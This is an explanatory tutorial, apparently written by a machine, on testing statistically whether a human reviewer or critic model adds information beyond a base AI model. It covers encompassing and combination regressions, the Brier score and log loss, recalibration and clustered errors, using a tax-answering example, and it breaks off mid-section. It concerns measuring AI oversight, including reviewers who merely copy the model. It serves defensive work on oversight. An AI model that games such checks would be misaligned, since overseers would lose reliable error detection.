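# Testing whether an oversight layer adds information beyond the base model

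## The question and the data needed to answer it

An oversight layer is a person or a second AI system that checks a first AI system's output for errors before anyone relies on it. It may be a human reviewer, a critic model trained to find faults in another model's answers, or a judge who hears two models argue opposite sides of a question. Its contribution depends on whether its verdicts contain information about the truth that the first system's output lacks. Statisticians can test this, largely with methods economists developed to compare rival forecasts.

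The running example is a company that uses a language model, the base model, to answer its customers' tax questions. With each answer, the model gives a probability, b, that the answer is correct. A reviewer, the overseer, then approves or rejects the answer, and r is her verdict. Months later, an official ruling shows whether the answer was correct (y = 1) or not (y = 0). The verdict holds incremental information if someone who already knows b can predict y better by also knowing r.

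The question matters because an overseer who only repeats the model gives assurance without checking anything. The company's files would show two assessments of every answer when only one took place, and any error the model made with confidence would pass both. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes human oversight as the safeguard every legal regime relies on, including the EU's AI Act. On safety-critical engineering, *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) warns that a recorded human acceptance does not by itself establish that the accepted item is correct. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output, and notes that in aviation and monitoring tasks it has led people to overlook problems the automated system failed to flag, which are the kind of problems the company hired a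 reviewer to catch.

Approval rates do not show whether an oversight layer adds information. If the base model is right 98% of the time, a careful reviewer should approve nearly everything, and a reviewer who approves outputs without reading them will have a similar approval rate.

### Three questions that come apart

Asking whether a reviewer is any good can mean asking any of three questions, which can have different answers: is she more accurate than the model, do her verdicts add information to the model's output, and does the system perform better with her in it?

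Suppose the model has answered 1,000 questions. It gave 500 of its answers a 0.9 probability of being correct, and 450 of those were correct. It gave the other 500 a probability of 0.6, and only 200 of those were correct. Both probabilities are above 0.5, so the model's implied verdict is always "correct", which is right for 650 of the 1,000 answers.

Two reviewers assess all 1,000 answers. Tom looks only at the model's probability: he approves at 0.9 and rejects at 0.6. Ines reads the answers, with these results:

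| Model's probability | Ines's verdict | Answers | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | approve | 270 | 250 | 93% |
| 0.9 | reject | 230 | 200 | 87% |
| 0.6 | approve | 230 | 140 | 61% |
| 0.6 | reject | 270 | 60 | 22% |

Ines is right 630 times (390 correct answers approved, 240 wrong ones rejected), so she is less accurate than the model. But her verdicts add a good deal of information beyond b, because among the answers the model scored at 0.6, those she approved were correct 61% of the time and those she rejected 22% of the time. Tom is right 750 times, which makes him much more accurate than the model, but his verdicts add no information because anyone who knows b can predict them.

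Whether the system improves depends on how the company uses the reviewer's verdicts. In the table below, a decision is right when the company releases a correct answer or withholds a wrong one. With no reviewer, the company releases every answer and is right 650 times.

| Reviewer and company rule | More accurate than the model? | Adds information? | System better than the model alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
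| Ines; withhold whatever she rejects | No (63% against 65%) | Yes | No (63% against 65%) |
| Ines; heed her only where the model gave 0.6 | No (63% against 65%) | Yes | Yes (80% against 65%) |
| Tom; withhold whatever he rejects | Yes (75% against 65%) | No | Yes (75% against 65%) |

Tom's row is a problem for anyone who judges oversight by results alone. The system improves with him in it, but the company could get the same 75% without paying a reviewer by withholding every answer below 0.9.

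*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) uses a small model to show how a less accurate predictor can still add information. The outcome is Y = X + U + ε₁, where ε₁ is noise. An algorithm is given only X and predicts X. A human expert sees both X and U but registers only whether each is positive or negative, and her predictions are noisy, so she predicts sign(X) + sign(U) + ε₂. Under some natural distributions the algorithm is far more accurate, even after the analyst rescales the expert's predictions in her favor. Her predictions still contain information about the sign of U, which no algorithm given only X can recover.

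The same researchers found this pattern in the records of 3,617 emergency patients with gastrointestinal bleeding. Physicians' decisions to admit or discharge matched what patients turned out to need in 55% of cases. A rule that admitted everyone above 7 points on a standard risk score was right in 79%. Much of the difference probably reflects the physicians' caution, since they sent home almost nobody who needed care, while the rule missed about a quarter of such patients. Physicians could still distinguish between patients who were identical on all nine characteristics used in the score.

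A less accurate overseer can also improve a working system, as Ines does under the selective rule. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people and an AI rater checked 1,918 AI-written sentences for factual accuracy. The AI rater was right on 87.7% of them, and the human majority vote on 80.6%. Using the human vote only where the AI rater's confidence was 0.62 or lower raised accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers chose that cut-off on the same sentences, which slightly inflates the figure, but a range of other cut-offs also beat the AI rater alone.

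Available information often goes unused, however. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 227 radiologists. It measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen diseased case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. The AI scored 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. The radiologists' own reports still helped predict the diagnosis after accounting for the AI's prediction, and an ideal combination of the two would have reached 0.88. But radiologists who saw the AI's predictions did no better on average than those who did not. They gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own readings, even though both came from the same X-ray.

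Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, ran into a similar problem on 3,957 safety-related items. Committees of three people were right on 62.5% and the AI on 65.3%. A selector that always picked whichever was right would have reached 78.0%, but the selection rules they tried scored 0.3 points below the better single source on average. The 78.0% does not show that the people knew anything the AI did not. On a two-choice question, a coin flip is right on half of the AI's errors, so a perfect selector choosing between the AI and a coin would also beat the AI alone.

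The result also depends on the baseline. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, humans with AI did better than humans alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the human or the AI alone by 0.23. In one task, spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%, which was better than the people alone but worse than the AI alone. For oversight, the relevant baseline is the base model alone, since that is what the company would run without a reviewer. Complementarity, a stricter standard, requires the pair to beat the better of its two members. Ines and the model meet it under the selective rule, but Tom and the model do not, because the pair only matches Tom.

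### Scoring probabilities

The tests need a way to grade probabilities as well as plain verdicts, and three ideas cover most of it.

A forecaster is well calibrated if events she gives probability p happen a share p of the time. The teaching note *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) gives the example that it should snow on 90% of the days for which the forecast gave a 90% chance of snow. The company's model is well calibrated at 0.9 but poorly calibrated at 0.6, where only 40% of its answers were correct. A model can be perfectly calibrated without separating good answers from bad ones, for example by giving every answer a probability of 0.65 when 65% of them are correct.

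The Brier score (Brier, 1950, *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*) is the mean squared difference between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes, with outcomes coded 0 or 1. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.9 scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not, while a forecast of 0.5 always scores 0.25.

Log loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened, averaged over items. A forecast of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.105 nats if the event happens and 2.303 nats if it does not. Log loss and the Brier score differ most at the extremes. If a forecaster gives a probability of 1 to something that fails to happen, the Brier score is 1 and the log loss is infinite. Analysts therefore move forecasts slightly away from 0 and 1 before computing log loss. They also cannot treat a bare "approve" as a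 probability of 1, so they first convert each verdict into the share of such verdicts that proved right.

Both measures are proper scoring rules. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a rule as proper if a forecaster gets her best expected score by reporting what she believes. The absolute difference between forecast and outcome is not proper. A forecaster who believes an event has a 70% chance expects to lose 0.42 if she reports 0.7 but only 0.30 if she reports 1, so she has a reason to exaggerate.

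Applied to the running case, with the 1,000 answers standing for the model's output in general, the measures give:

| Forecast that each answer is correct | Brier score | Log loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Model's probability as given | 0.185 | 0.540 |
| Model's probability, with 0.6 corrected to 0.4 | 0.165 | 0.499 |
| Corrected probability plus Tom's verdict | 0.165 | 0.499 |
| Corrected probability plus Ines's verdict | 0.146 | 0.457 |

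The improvement from the first row to the second requires only past outcomes, without an overseer. An analyst who compared Tom with the uncorrected model would mistakenly credit him with that improvement. Ines's contribution is the further drop, which in log loss is 0.042 nats per answer, the log-likelihood gain.

Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026) guarded against the same mistake in *When Do Language Models Add Value?* by recalibrating their baseline first. On 4,974 forecasting questions, the best single language model had a Brier score 24.94% worse than the recalibrated forecasts of markets, crowds and statistical models. But combining four language models with those forecasts improved on the forecasts alone by 3.35%.

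Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, give the three questions a common formal footing. The value of a signal is the most it could reduce expected loss if someone used it perfectly. Its marginal value, in the notation used here, is

v(r | b) = v(r, b) − v(b),

the value of both signals together minus the value of the model's output alone. Actual performance falls short of this ideal by a penalty for imperfect use, which can exceed the marginal value and leave the system worse off. The authors write about an AI that advises a human, but the formula works equally well the other way round. They also prove that the ratio of marginal to standalone value can take any size from zero upwards, so a reviewer's accuracy on her own puts no limit in either direction on what she adds. Under log loss the value of a signal equals its mutual information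 with the outcome, a standard measure of how much one variable reveals about another. Ines's 0.042 nats is a quantity of this kind.

### One row per item

All the tests start from a table with one row for each item that the overseer assessed. For the tax company it might begin like this:

| Item | Model's probability (b) | Overseer's judgement (r) | Had the overseer seen b? | Outcome (y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
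| 1 | 0.9 | approve | no | 1 |
| 2 | 0.6 | reject | no | 0 |
| 3 | 0.6 | approve | yes | 1 |
| 4 | 0.9 | approve | yes | 0 |

The model's probability has to refer to the same event as the overseer's judgement, here that the answer is correct, and the company should store that probability before the review begins. If the company keeps only the answer, a reviewer like Tom will seem to add information, because the table won't contain the model's probability that he copied. Some systems give no probability. Jain and colleagues dealt with this by running their AI rater 50 times on each sentence and recording the share of valid runs that agreed with the most common rating.

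The overseer's judgment is more useful as a probability than as a yes or no, because a probability separates a confident rejection from a doubtful one. Agarwal and colleagues had their radiologists set a probability for each disease on a slider and also recommend for or against treatment.

The dataset needs a column recording which judgement came first, because the order affects the measurements. Independent elicitation means collecting the overseer's judgement before she sees the model's verdict or confidence. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) lists this among the conditions under which a human review can contribute independence, and suggests tracking the share of decisions for which the overseer's judgement was recorded first. When Tiwari and colleagues showed their language models the existing forecast first, the Brier score gain from combining the two forecasts fell from 0.00153 to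 0.00072. The best data include judgements made both with and without sight of the model's output. In one part of the radiology experiment, 33 radiologists read the same X-rays with and without the AI's predictions, in sessions at least two weeks apart. Many companies will have only judgements from reviewers who saw the model's answer first, and these require separate methods.

The outcome is usually the hardest column to fill, because it has to come from somewhere other than the model and the overseer. If the company records an answer as correct whenever the reviewer approved it, she will appear infallible. A less obvious difficulty is the selective labels problem, in which the verdict determines whether the outcome is ever observed. Customers act only on answers that the company releases, so official rulings arrive only for approved answers, and nobody finds out how many of the rejections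 were mistakes. The company can fix this by having outside experts judge a random sample of the rejected answers without seeing b or r.

In the emergency-room study, the hospital's division of labour provided much of the needed data. One physician decided on admission, a specialist usually decided later whether the patient needed urgent treatment, and the records showed whether patients who had gone home came back within 30 days. The radiology experiment had no such record, since many chest conditions have no definitive test. Agarwal and colleagues instead asked five experienced chest radiologists to judge every case, and counted a disease as present if their average probability exceeded one half. This avoids selective labels, but the five may share blind spots with the radiologists under study, in which case agreement between the two groups would be mistaken for knowledge that the AI lacks.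 The main results held when Agarwal and colleagues defined the standard in several other ways, including one that kept only the cases on which the experts were clearly decided.

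## How encompassing and combination regressions work

The algebra is simplest when the model and the overseer both estimate a quantity, so suppose the tax company's model also estimates how much tax each customer owes. Here b is the model's estimate, r is the reviewer's estimate, which she makes without seeing the model's, and y is the final bill. In the economists' original problem, b and r were forecasts of the same quantity, such as next quarter's national output.

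### The best weight on the overseer's estimate

An analyst can combine the two estimates by starting at the model's and moving some fraction λ of the way towards the overseer's:

combined estimate = b + λ(r − b)

The combined estimate gives weight λ to the overseer's estimate and 1 − λ to the model's. It equals the model's estimate at λ = 0, the overseer's at λ = 1, and the average of the two at λ = 0.5. The best λ minimizes the combined estimate's mean squared error.

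Tiwari and colleagues derive it from two quantities. Let e = b − y be the model's error and d = r − b the overseer's disagreement with the model. The combined estimate misses the truth by e + λd, so its mean squared error is

E[(e + λd)²] = E[e²] + 2λE[de] + λ²E[d²],

where E[ ] means the average over items. The term E[e²] is the error of the model alone. The other two terms make an upward-opening parabola in λ, and setting its slope to zero gives the lowest point:

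λ = −E[de] / E[d²]

Putting this value back into the formula gives the reduction in mean squared error:

gain = (E[de])² / E[d²]

Whether the overseer helps depends on E[de], which measures how her disagreements with the model relate to its errors. She helps if she tends to go lower where the model is too high and higher where it is too low. An overseer can disagree often and by large amounts but still contribute nothing if her disagreements are unrelated to the model's errors.

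Here are six customers, with all amounts in hundreds of dollars:

| Customer | Model (b) | Overseer (r) | Final bill (y) | y − b | r − b | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 54 | 53 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| 2 | 32 | 30 | 33 | 1 | −2 | −2 |
| 3 | 71 | 65 | 68 | −3 | −6 | 18 |
| 4 | 44 | 49 | 44 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 5 | 28 | 27 | 26 | −2 | −1 | 2 |
| 6 | 60 | 63 | 61 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

The table uses y − b, the correction the model needed, which removes the minus sign from the formula for λ. The products add up to 33 and the squared disagreements to 91, so λ = 33/91 = 0.36. The model's squared errors add up to 24 and the overseer's to 49, yet those of the combined estimate add up to only 12. (Six customers are far too few to establish anything, as the test below confirms.)

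This calculation is a least-squares regression of y − b on r − b with no intercept, and λ is the slope.

### Error sizes and their correlation

The weight can also be written in terms of how large the errors are and how closely they move together. Let σ₁ be the standard deviation of the model's errors, σ₂ that of the overseer's, and ρ the correlation between them, and suppose that both sets of errors average zero. The overseer's error is e + d, so E[d²] = σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂ and E[de] = ρσ₁σ₂ − σ₁². The best weight becomes

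λ = (σ₁² − ρσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂).

This weight minimises the variance of the combined error, the approach Bates and Granger (1969) introduced in *The Combination of Forecasts*. They combined two sets of airline passenger forecasts and found that the combination could have a lower mean squared error than either set alone.

If the model has σ₁ = 1 and a much worse overseer has σ₂ = 1.5, the overseer's mean squared error is 2.25 times the model's. With ρ = 0.4, the numerator is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 and the denominator is 1 + 2.25 − 1.2 = 2.05. The best weight λ is therefore about 0.195, which reduces the model's mean squared error by 0.4²/2.05, or about 7.8%. Any λ between zero and twice the best value improves on the model, but a plain average of the two estimates (λ = 0.5) would raise the mean squared error by 11%.

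Keeping the two standard deviations fixed and changing only the correlation gives:

| Correlation of errors (ρ) | Best weight on the overseer (λ) | Reduction in mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.31 | 31% |
| 0.2 | 0.26 | 18% |
| 0.4 | 0.20 | 7.8% |
| 0.67 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.8 | −0.24 | 4.7% |

The weight is zero when the numerator is zero, which happens when

ρ = σ₁/σ₂.

An overseer who copies the model and adds noise produces exactly this pattern. Suppose r = b + n, where n is uncorrelated with the model's error e. Her error is then e + n, and its covariance with the model's error is σ₁². Dividing by σ₁σ₂ gives a correlation of σ₁/σ₂.

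A low correlation between the two sets of errors is therefore weak evidence of independent knowledge. If a copier's noise makes her error standard deviation three times the model's, her errors have a correlation of only 0.33 with the model's, which might make her look fairly independent. Her estimate should get a positive weight only if the correlation is below σ₁/σ₂, and this threshold falls as her noise increases.

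The size of λ is also a poor guide to how much the overseer contributes. When she and the model are equally accurate, λ is 0.5 for any correlation ρ below 1, but combining the two reduces the model's mean squared error by a fraction (1 − ρ)/2. With ρ = 0.98, she gets half the weight but reduces the mean squared error by only 1%. An analyst should therefore report this reduction alongside λ.

### What a negative weight means

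In the last row of the table, ρ exceeds σ₁/σ₂ and the weight on the overseer's estimate is negative. This overseer repeats the model's errors and makes them larger. When the model is $100 too high, she is on average $120 too high, so the combined estimate improves by moving away from hers. Few companies would want to run a review process this way, but her estimates do contain information about y because they show the direction of the model's error.

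A negative weight does not have to mean bad judgement. Fair and Shiller (1988), in *The Informational Content of Ex Ante Forecasts*, found that two commercial forecasts of US output got significantly negative weights when paired with a survey of forecasters made later in the quarter. They offered an explanation. Suppose the best forecast early in the quarter is X₁, and news worth X₂ then arrives, so that the best forecast becomes X₁ + X₂. If only a third of the survey's respondents use the news, the survey average is X₁ + X₂/3. A regression will put a weight of 3 on the survey and −2 on the early forecast, because

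3(X₁ + X₂/3) − 2X₁ = X₁ + X₂.

The early forecaster did as well as anyone could have at the time. Subtracting its forecast from the survey's isolates the later news, to which the survey gave too little weight. The same could happen when a tax reviewer with last year's rules checks a model that has this year's rules but gives them too little weight.

Whether to count negative weights depends on the question. Clements and Harvey (2006) note in *Forecast Encompassing Tests and Probability Forecasts* that the usual test is one-sided and detects only a positive weight. That suits a company deciding whether to move its estimates towards the reviewer's. An analyst who wants to know whether r holds any information at all needs a two-sided test. The difference can matter. In Tiwari and colleagues' comparison of matched pools, those that allowed negative weights had a Brier score of 0.07319, against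 0.07386 for those that did not.

A weight near zero can also come from averaging over different kinds of item. Suppose the overseer's best weight is 0.4 on income tax and −0.4 on sales tax, and the overseer disagrees with the model equally often and by equal amounts on both. The best single weight is then zero. Tiwari and colleagues show that the single weight is always an average of the group weights, where each group counts in proportion to its share of items times its mean squared disagreement, E[d²]. The gain from using separate weights is the average of E[d²] × (group weight − single weight)² over the groups. On their forecasting questions, separate weights for each source of forecasts lowered the Brier score by a further 0.00109.

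### Four regressions and what they constrain

The formula b + λ(r − b) gives b a weight of 1 − λ and r a weight of λ, so the weights must add up to one. Economists have disagreed about whether to impose this constraint, and the four best-known versions of the regression differ mainly in what they fix in advance.

Bates and Granger's version has no constant term, and its weights sum to one. If both estimates are right on average, so is any such combination. *Improved methods of combining forecasts* (Granger and Ramanathan, 1984) treats the problem as an ordinary regression of outcomes on forecasts. With no constant and weights that sum to one, the regression reproduces Bates and Granger's weights exactly (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022, *Forecast combinations*). Granger and Ramanathan compared this version with one whose weights can have any sum and another that also adds a constant. On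 forecasts of quarterly hog prices, they found that this last version did better than the usual practice of making the weights sum to one.

Chong and Hendry (1986), in *Econometric Evaluation of Linear Macro-Economic Models*, proposed a test for evaluating large economic models from the outside. It needs nothing from the models' owners except the forecasts, which makes it convenient for an auditor who cannot inspect an AI system. The analyst regresses one forecast's error on the other forecast, here y − b on r, which fixes the weight on b at one. If the overseer's estimate helps explain the model's error, the model's forecast does not encompass hers.

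Fair and Shiller (1990), in *Comparing Information in Forecasts from Econometric Models*, regressed actual values on both forecasts with nothing fixed:

y = α + β₁b + β₂r + residual

The equation is the one Granger and Ramanathan recommended, but Fair and Shiller used it to find out which forecasts contained information the others lacked. Their 1988 paper explains why they kept the constant α and did not require the weights to sum to one. If both forecasts are pure noise, both weights should be zero, which that requirement would rule out. Without the constant, a noise forecast could still get a weight because the outcome's average is not zero. Fair and Shiller also accepted only forecasts that used no information from the period being forecast, since a model with enough parameters can fit past outcomes perfectly and get a weight of one even if it forecasts poorly.

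The constraints can make an uninformative overseer look informative. Suppose the model exaggerates, so that when its estimate rises by a dollar, the final bill rises by only 75 cents on average. Let b have a variance of 4, which makes its covariance with y equal to 3. One overseer copies the model and adds noise with a variance of 1. Another writes down random numbers with a variance of 1. Both should get a weight of zero. With a constant in every regression, the weights are:

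| Regression | Equation | Weight on the copier | Weight on the random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights sum to one | y = α + (1 − λ)b + λr | 0 | 0.2 |
| Model's error on r | y − b = α + βr | −0.2 | 0 |
| Nothing fixed | y = α + β₁b + β₂r | 0 | 0 |

The model's estimates, b, need shrinking towards their average. If the weights must sum to one, the regression can reduce the weight on b only by giving some to r, even if r is random. If the weight on b is fixed at one, the regression can shrink the estimates by putting a negative weight on the copier's numbers, which rise and fall with the model's. The unrestricted regression can shrink b directly by setting β₁ to 0.75.

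Clements and Harvey work out the general conditions under which the three regressions agree. In their calculations, all three agreed when the forecasts came from statistical models fitted to the outcomes, but could disagree when the forecasts were inefficient in their use of information. Human judgements and a language model's stated estimates should be presumed inefficient in this sense until someone shows otherwise.

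Recalibrating b first, by regressing past bills on the model's estimates, removes the problem in both restricted versions, but it introduces estimated numbers into the test. In simulations with yes-or-no outcomes, Clements and Harvey fitted the forecasting models on half as many observations as there were forecasts to test. A test meant to give false alarms 5% of the time gave them about 14% of the time when the weights had to sum to one, and 8–10% of the time in the Chong–Hendry form. The unrestricted test's rate stayed close to 5% in large samples.

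The unrestricted regression is the safest default for detecting information, but the case for constraints is stronger when the goal is good combined estimates. Clemen (1986), in *Linear constraints and the efficiency of combined forecasts*, replied to Granger and Ramanathan that restrictions can make predictions more efficient, and found small gains on forecasts of US output. *A theoretical comparison of weight constraints in forecast combination and model averaging* (2025) adds that researchers make weights sum to one to keep the combination unbiased and to remove correlation between successive errors. A slightly wrong constraint can be worth having if it spares the analyst from estimating another parameter on little data. That may justify using the constraint in the company's software, but it doesn't make a nonzero λ evidence that the reviewer adds information.

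The regression tests both estimates at once. If only β₁ differs from zero, the model encompasses the overseer. If only β₂ does, the overseer encompasses the model, and the company could discard the model's estimate once it has hers. If both do, each estimate contains information that the other lacks. The Economics Network's *Forecast encompassing tests as a means of forecast comparison* gives a teaching example of a one-sided result, using 112 quarters of artificial data. The better forecast got a weight of 0.85, 25 times its standard error, and the worse one got a weight of 0.01, less than one standard error from zero. The Chong–Hendry regressions gave the same result, since the better forecast helped explain the worse one's errors but not the other way round.

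In the remaining case, neither weight clearly differs from zero. Both estimates may be useless, or they may be too similar for the regression to separate. Fair and Shiller had the second problem with the two commercial forecasters, whose predictions were so similar that neither was significant when the regression included both.

### Testing whether the weight is zero

An estimated weight is almost never exactly zero, even for an overseer who adds no information, so the analyst must judge whether it is further from zero than chance would explain. The usual method is a t-test, which divides the estimated weight by its standard error. The ordinary formula for that standard error assumes the spread of the residuals is the same whether the disagreement r − b is large or small.

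If the model's and overseer's errors are jointly normal, the assumption holds whenever the true λ is zero. Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold (1998) found in *Tests for Forecast Encompassing* that the test is not robust to non-normal errors. The problem can arise when easy and hard questions are mixed, because on hard questions the model is likely to make larger errors and the overseer is likely to disagree with it by more.

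Suppose 90% of items are easy and 10% are hard. The model's error and the disagreement each have a standard deviation of 1 on easy items and 3 on hard items. Within each group the two are independent, so the true λ is zero. The ordinary standard error formula multiplies the average squared error by the average squared disagreement, which gives 1.8 × 1.8 = 3.24. The correct formula multiplies the two squares for each item and then averages the products, which gives 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 81 = 9. The ordinary standard error is therefore too small by a factor of 1.67. In a large sample, a two-sided test at the 5% level will give a false alarm 24% of the time.

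The correction does not need a model of how the errors vary. For each item, the analyst computes the product

z = (y − b)(r − b),

which is the last column of the table of six customers. If the best λ is zero, these products average zero. The test statistic is their mean divided by its own standard error,

t = mean(z) / (s/√n),

where s is the standard deviation of the products and n is the number of items. The analyst compares it with a t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. Because s comes from the products themselves, it already reflects any tendency for large errors and large disagreements to occur together.

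For the six customers, the mean product is 5.5 with a standard error of 3.18, so t = 1.73. The ordinary regression formula gives t = 2.23. The threshold for a one-sided test at the 5% level is 2.02, so we would conclude that the overseer adds information under the ordinary test but not under the corrected one.

For the unrestricted regression, Clements and Harvey give a version of the same test:

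1. Regress y on a constant and b, and keep the residuals.
2. Regress r on a constant and b, and keep those residuals too.
3. Multiply the two residuals for each item, and test whether the products average zero.

The residuals from r are the part of the overseer's estimate that the analyst could not have predicted from the model's estimate. Any information the overseer adds in a linear combination must be in these residuals. Alternatively, the analyst can run the unrestricted regression and replace the ordinary standard error with one that allows for unequal spread, as Fair and Shiller did. Clements and Harvey report that the tests based on products generally performed better in preliminary work.

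These tests can fail if the overseer is a statistical model that contains the base model, such as a critic that uses all of the base model's inputs and a few more. If the extra inputs are useless, the two models' forecasts become identical as the data grow. The products and their standard deviation then shrink towards zero together, and their ratio no longer follows the expected distribution. This problem does not arise with a human reviewer. *Direct Multi-Step Forecast based Comparison of Nested Models via an Encompassing Test* (Pitarakis, 2023) proposes a solution. The mean product equals the base model's mean squared error minus the average product of the two models' errors. Pitarakis estimates that second average by splitting the items into two unequal parts and weighting their means equally. This keeps the variance of the difference from vanishing, and the resulting statistic follows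 a normal distribution in large samples.

### Items that share a source or a reviewer

The formula s/√n assumes that items are independent, but often they are not. If 20 customers ask about the same deduction and one ruling settles all their bills, the model will tend to be wrong about all of them or none, and a reviewer who happens to know the rule will look well informed on all 20.

The effect can be large even when items within a group are only slightly alike. If each group contains m items and the products within a group have a correlation of c, the variance of the mean is 1 + (m − 1)c times what the simple formula gives. With 1,000 items in 50 groups of 20 and a correlation of 0.1, the variance is 2.9 times as large, so the standard error should be 1.7 times as large. The 1,000 items then provide about as much evidence as 345 independent ones.

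The remedy is to cluster the standard errors. In the simplest version, the analyst adds up the products within each group and runs the t-test on the group totals, so the sample size is the number of groups rather than the number of items. Tiwari and colleagues clustered their 4,974 forecasting questions into 4,119 groups that concerned the same event or series. The groups averaged only 1.2 questions each, so the adjustment may have been small. It would matter much more for a tax company whose thousands of bills depend on a few dozen rulings.

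Errors in economic forecasts can also be correlated over time. A forecast made four quarters ahead shares three of those quarters with the next one, so a single surprise affects several errors in a row. Fair and Shiller corrected their standard errors for this overlap. In *The Evaluation of Economic Forecasts*, Harvey (1997) recommends a test that is robust to both this correlation and non-normal errors. For forecasts that do not come from a well-specified model, Clements and Harvey advise allowing for correlation beyond the overlap, because people may repeat a mistake even after evidence against it is available.

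Reviewers form groups too, because they differ in skill and each has habits that carry over from one bill to the next. If five reviewers share the work and the company wants to know whether reviewers like these add information, it has only five groups, even if they checked thousands of bills. With four degrees of freedom, the two-sided 5% threshold for t rises from 1.96 to 2.78, and a standard error based on five group totals is unreliable. If the company asks only about the five people it employs, it can cluster by ruling alone, but the answer will not apply to reviewers it hires later.

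## Testing when the outcome is right or wrong

Most oversight outcomes are binary. The tax company mainly wants to know whether each answer is correct, so b is again a probability and y is 1 or 0. The regressions for dollar amounts still apply, because the Brier score is a mean squared error. Clements and Harvey extended encompassing tests to probability forecasts on this basis. The analyst assumes that

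P(y = 1) = α + β₁b + β₂r

and tests whether β₂ is zero. Least squares finds the weights that minimize the Brier score, and maximum likelihood finds those that minimize log loss. In the cases Clements and Harvey calculated, the two scores agreed on whether one forecast encompassed the other. The tests can still disagree on a particular sample, because log loss penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. The log-loss test also gave too many false alarms in simulations with few forecasts.

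That last problem affected one of Clements and Harvey's applications, which compared two models of the chance of a US recession over 80 quarters. One model used the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates, and the other used oil prices. The interest-rate forecasts clearly added information to the oil-price forecasts. When Clements and Harvey tested whether the oil-price forecasts added information to the interest-rate forecasts, the log-loss test gave a p-value of 0.060. They discounted this borderline result because the test rejects too easily in small samples, and concluded that the interest-rate model encompassed the oil-price model.

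A linear model can predict probabilities below 0 or above 1. If β₂ is 0.2, an approval raises the predicted chance of a correct answer by 20 percentage points whatever the model's probability b, which is impossible when b is already 0.95. In Tiwari and colleagues' study, about 2% of the combined forecasts fell outside the range from 0 to 1 before the researchers clipped them to it.

### Working in log-odds

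Logistic regression avoids this by working with log-odds. The odds of an event are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds, or logit, are the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability of 0.5 has a logit of 0, 0.9 has a logit of 2.2, and 0.99 has a logit of 4.6. The logistic encompassing regression is

logit P(y = 1) = α + β₁ logit(b) + β₂r,

where r is 1 for an approval and 0 for a rejection. If the reviewer gives a probability, logit(r) replaces r. If the model is calibrated and encompasses the reviewer, then α = 0, β₁ = 1 and β₂ = 0.

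Log-odds are a natural scale for this because independent pieces of evidence add up on it. Suppose b is calibrated and, among correct answers and among wrong ones, the reviewer's verdict is unrelated to b. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds after an approval are

logit(b) + ln[P(approve | correct) / P(approve | wrong)].

A rejection adds the corresponding term, and β₂ is the difference between the two terms. e^β₂ is the odds of a correct answer after an approval divided by the odds after a rejection, for the same b.

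*Combining qualitative forecasts using logit* (Kamstra and Kennedy, 1998) proposed combining forecasts by logit regression. The method can combine probability forecasts with forecasts that carry no probability, which the company needs when its model gives a number and its reviewer only approves or rejects. Billakanti and Shin (2025), in *At-Risk Transformation for U.S. Recession Prediction*, used a similar method, a probit regression on the log-odds of two forecasts. For forecasts three months ahead, their own model got a coefficient of 0.630 and a standard benchmark got 0.003 (p = 0.958). The test covered 420 months, but only 36 were recession months, and these came from four recessions, so the outcomes were far from independent.

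With a single β₂, a verdict shifts the log-odds by the same amount at every level of b. But Ines's verdicts were much more informative where the model gave 0.6 than where it gave 0.9. With one coefficient for all 1,000 answers, her approval multiplies the odds by about 4.1, and her verdicts reduce log loss by 0.038 nats per answer. Adding an interaction term, r × logit(b), lets the effect vary with b and increases the reduction to the full 0.042 nats.

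The choice of combining formula can therefore change whether one set of forecasts encompasses another, as Clements and Harvey (2011) showed in *Combining probability forecasts*. In *Forecast Encompassing Tests for the Expected Shortfall*, Dimitriadis and Schnaitmann (2020) define encompassing only with respect to a particular scoring rule and combining formula.

The linear and logistic regressions agree when b is calibrated and the reviewer adds nothing. The chance of a correct answer is then b whatever she decides, and both regressions can reproduce this exactly with β₂ = 0. If b is miscalibrated, either regression may give weight to a reviewer who adds nothing.

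### Recalibrating the model first

A miscalibrated model makes errors that someone could predict from b alone. Any second forecast that is correlated with b can then appear to correct those errors. Suppose Tom, who looks only at the model's probability, now approves answers at 0.9 and rejects everything lower. There are equally many answers at each of three levels:

| Model's probability | Share correct | Tom's verdict |
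|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 60% | reject |
| 0.75 | 65% | reject |
| 0.90 | 90% | approve |

The model is calibrated except at 0.75, where it is overconfident. Tom's approval only marks the point where the model's probabilities become reliable again, but the logistic regression gives β₁ = 0.31 and β₂ = 1.24, so his approval appears to multiply the odds of a correct answer by about 3.5. If the analyst first replaces 0.75 with 0.65, the regression gives β₁ = 1 and β₂ = 0.

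There are two common ways to recalibrate. Platt scaling fits a straight line in log-odds to past outcomes,

logit(c) = a + s × logit(b),

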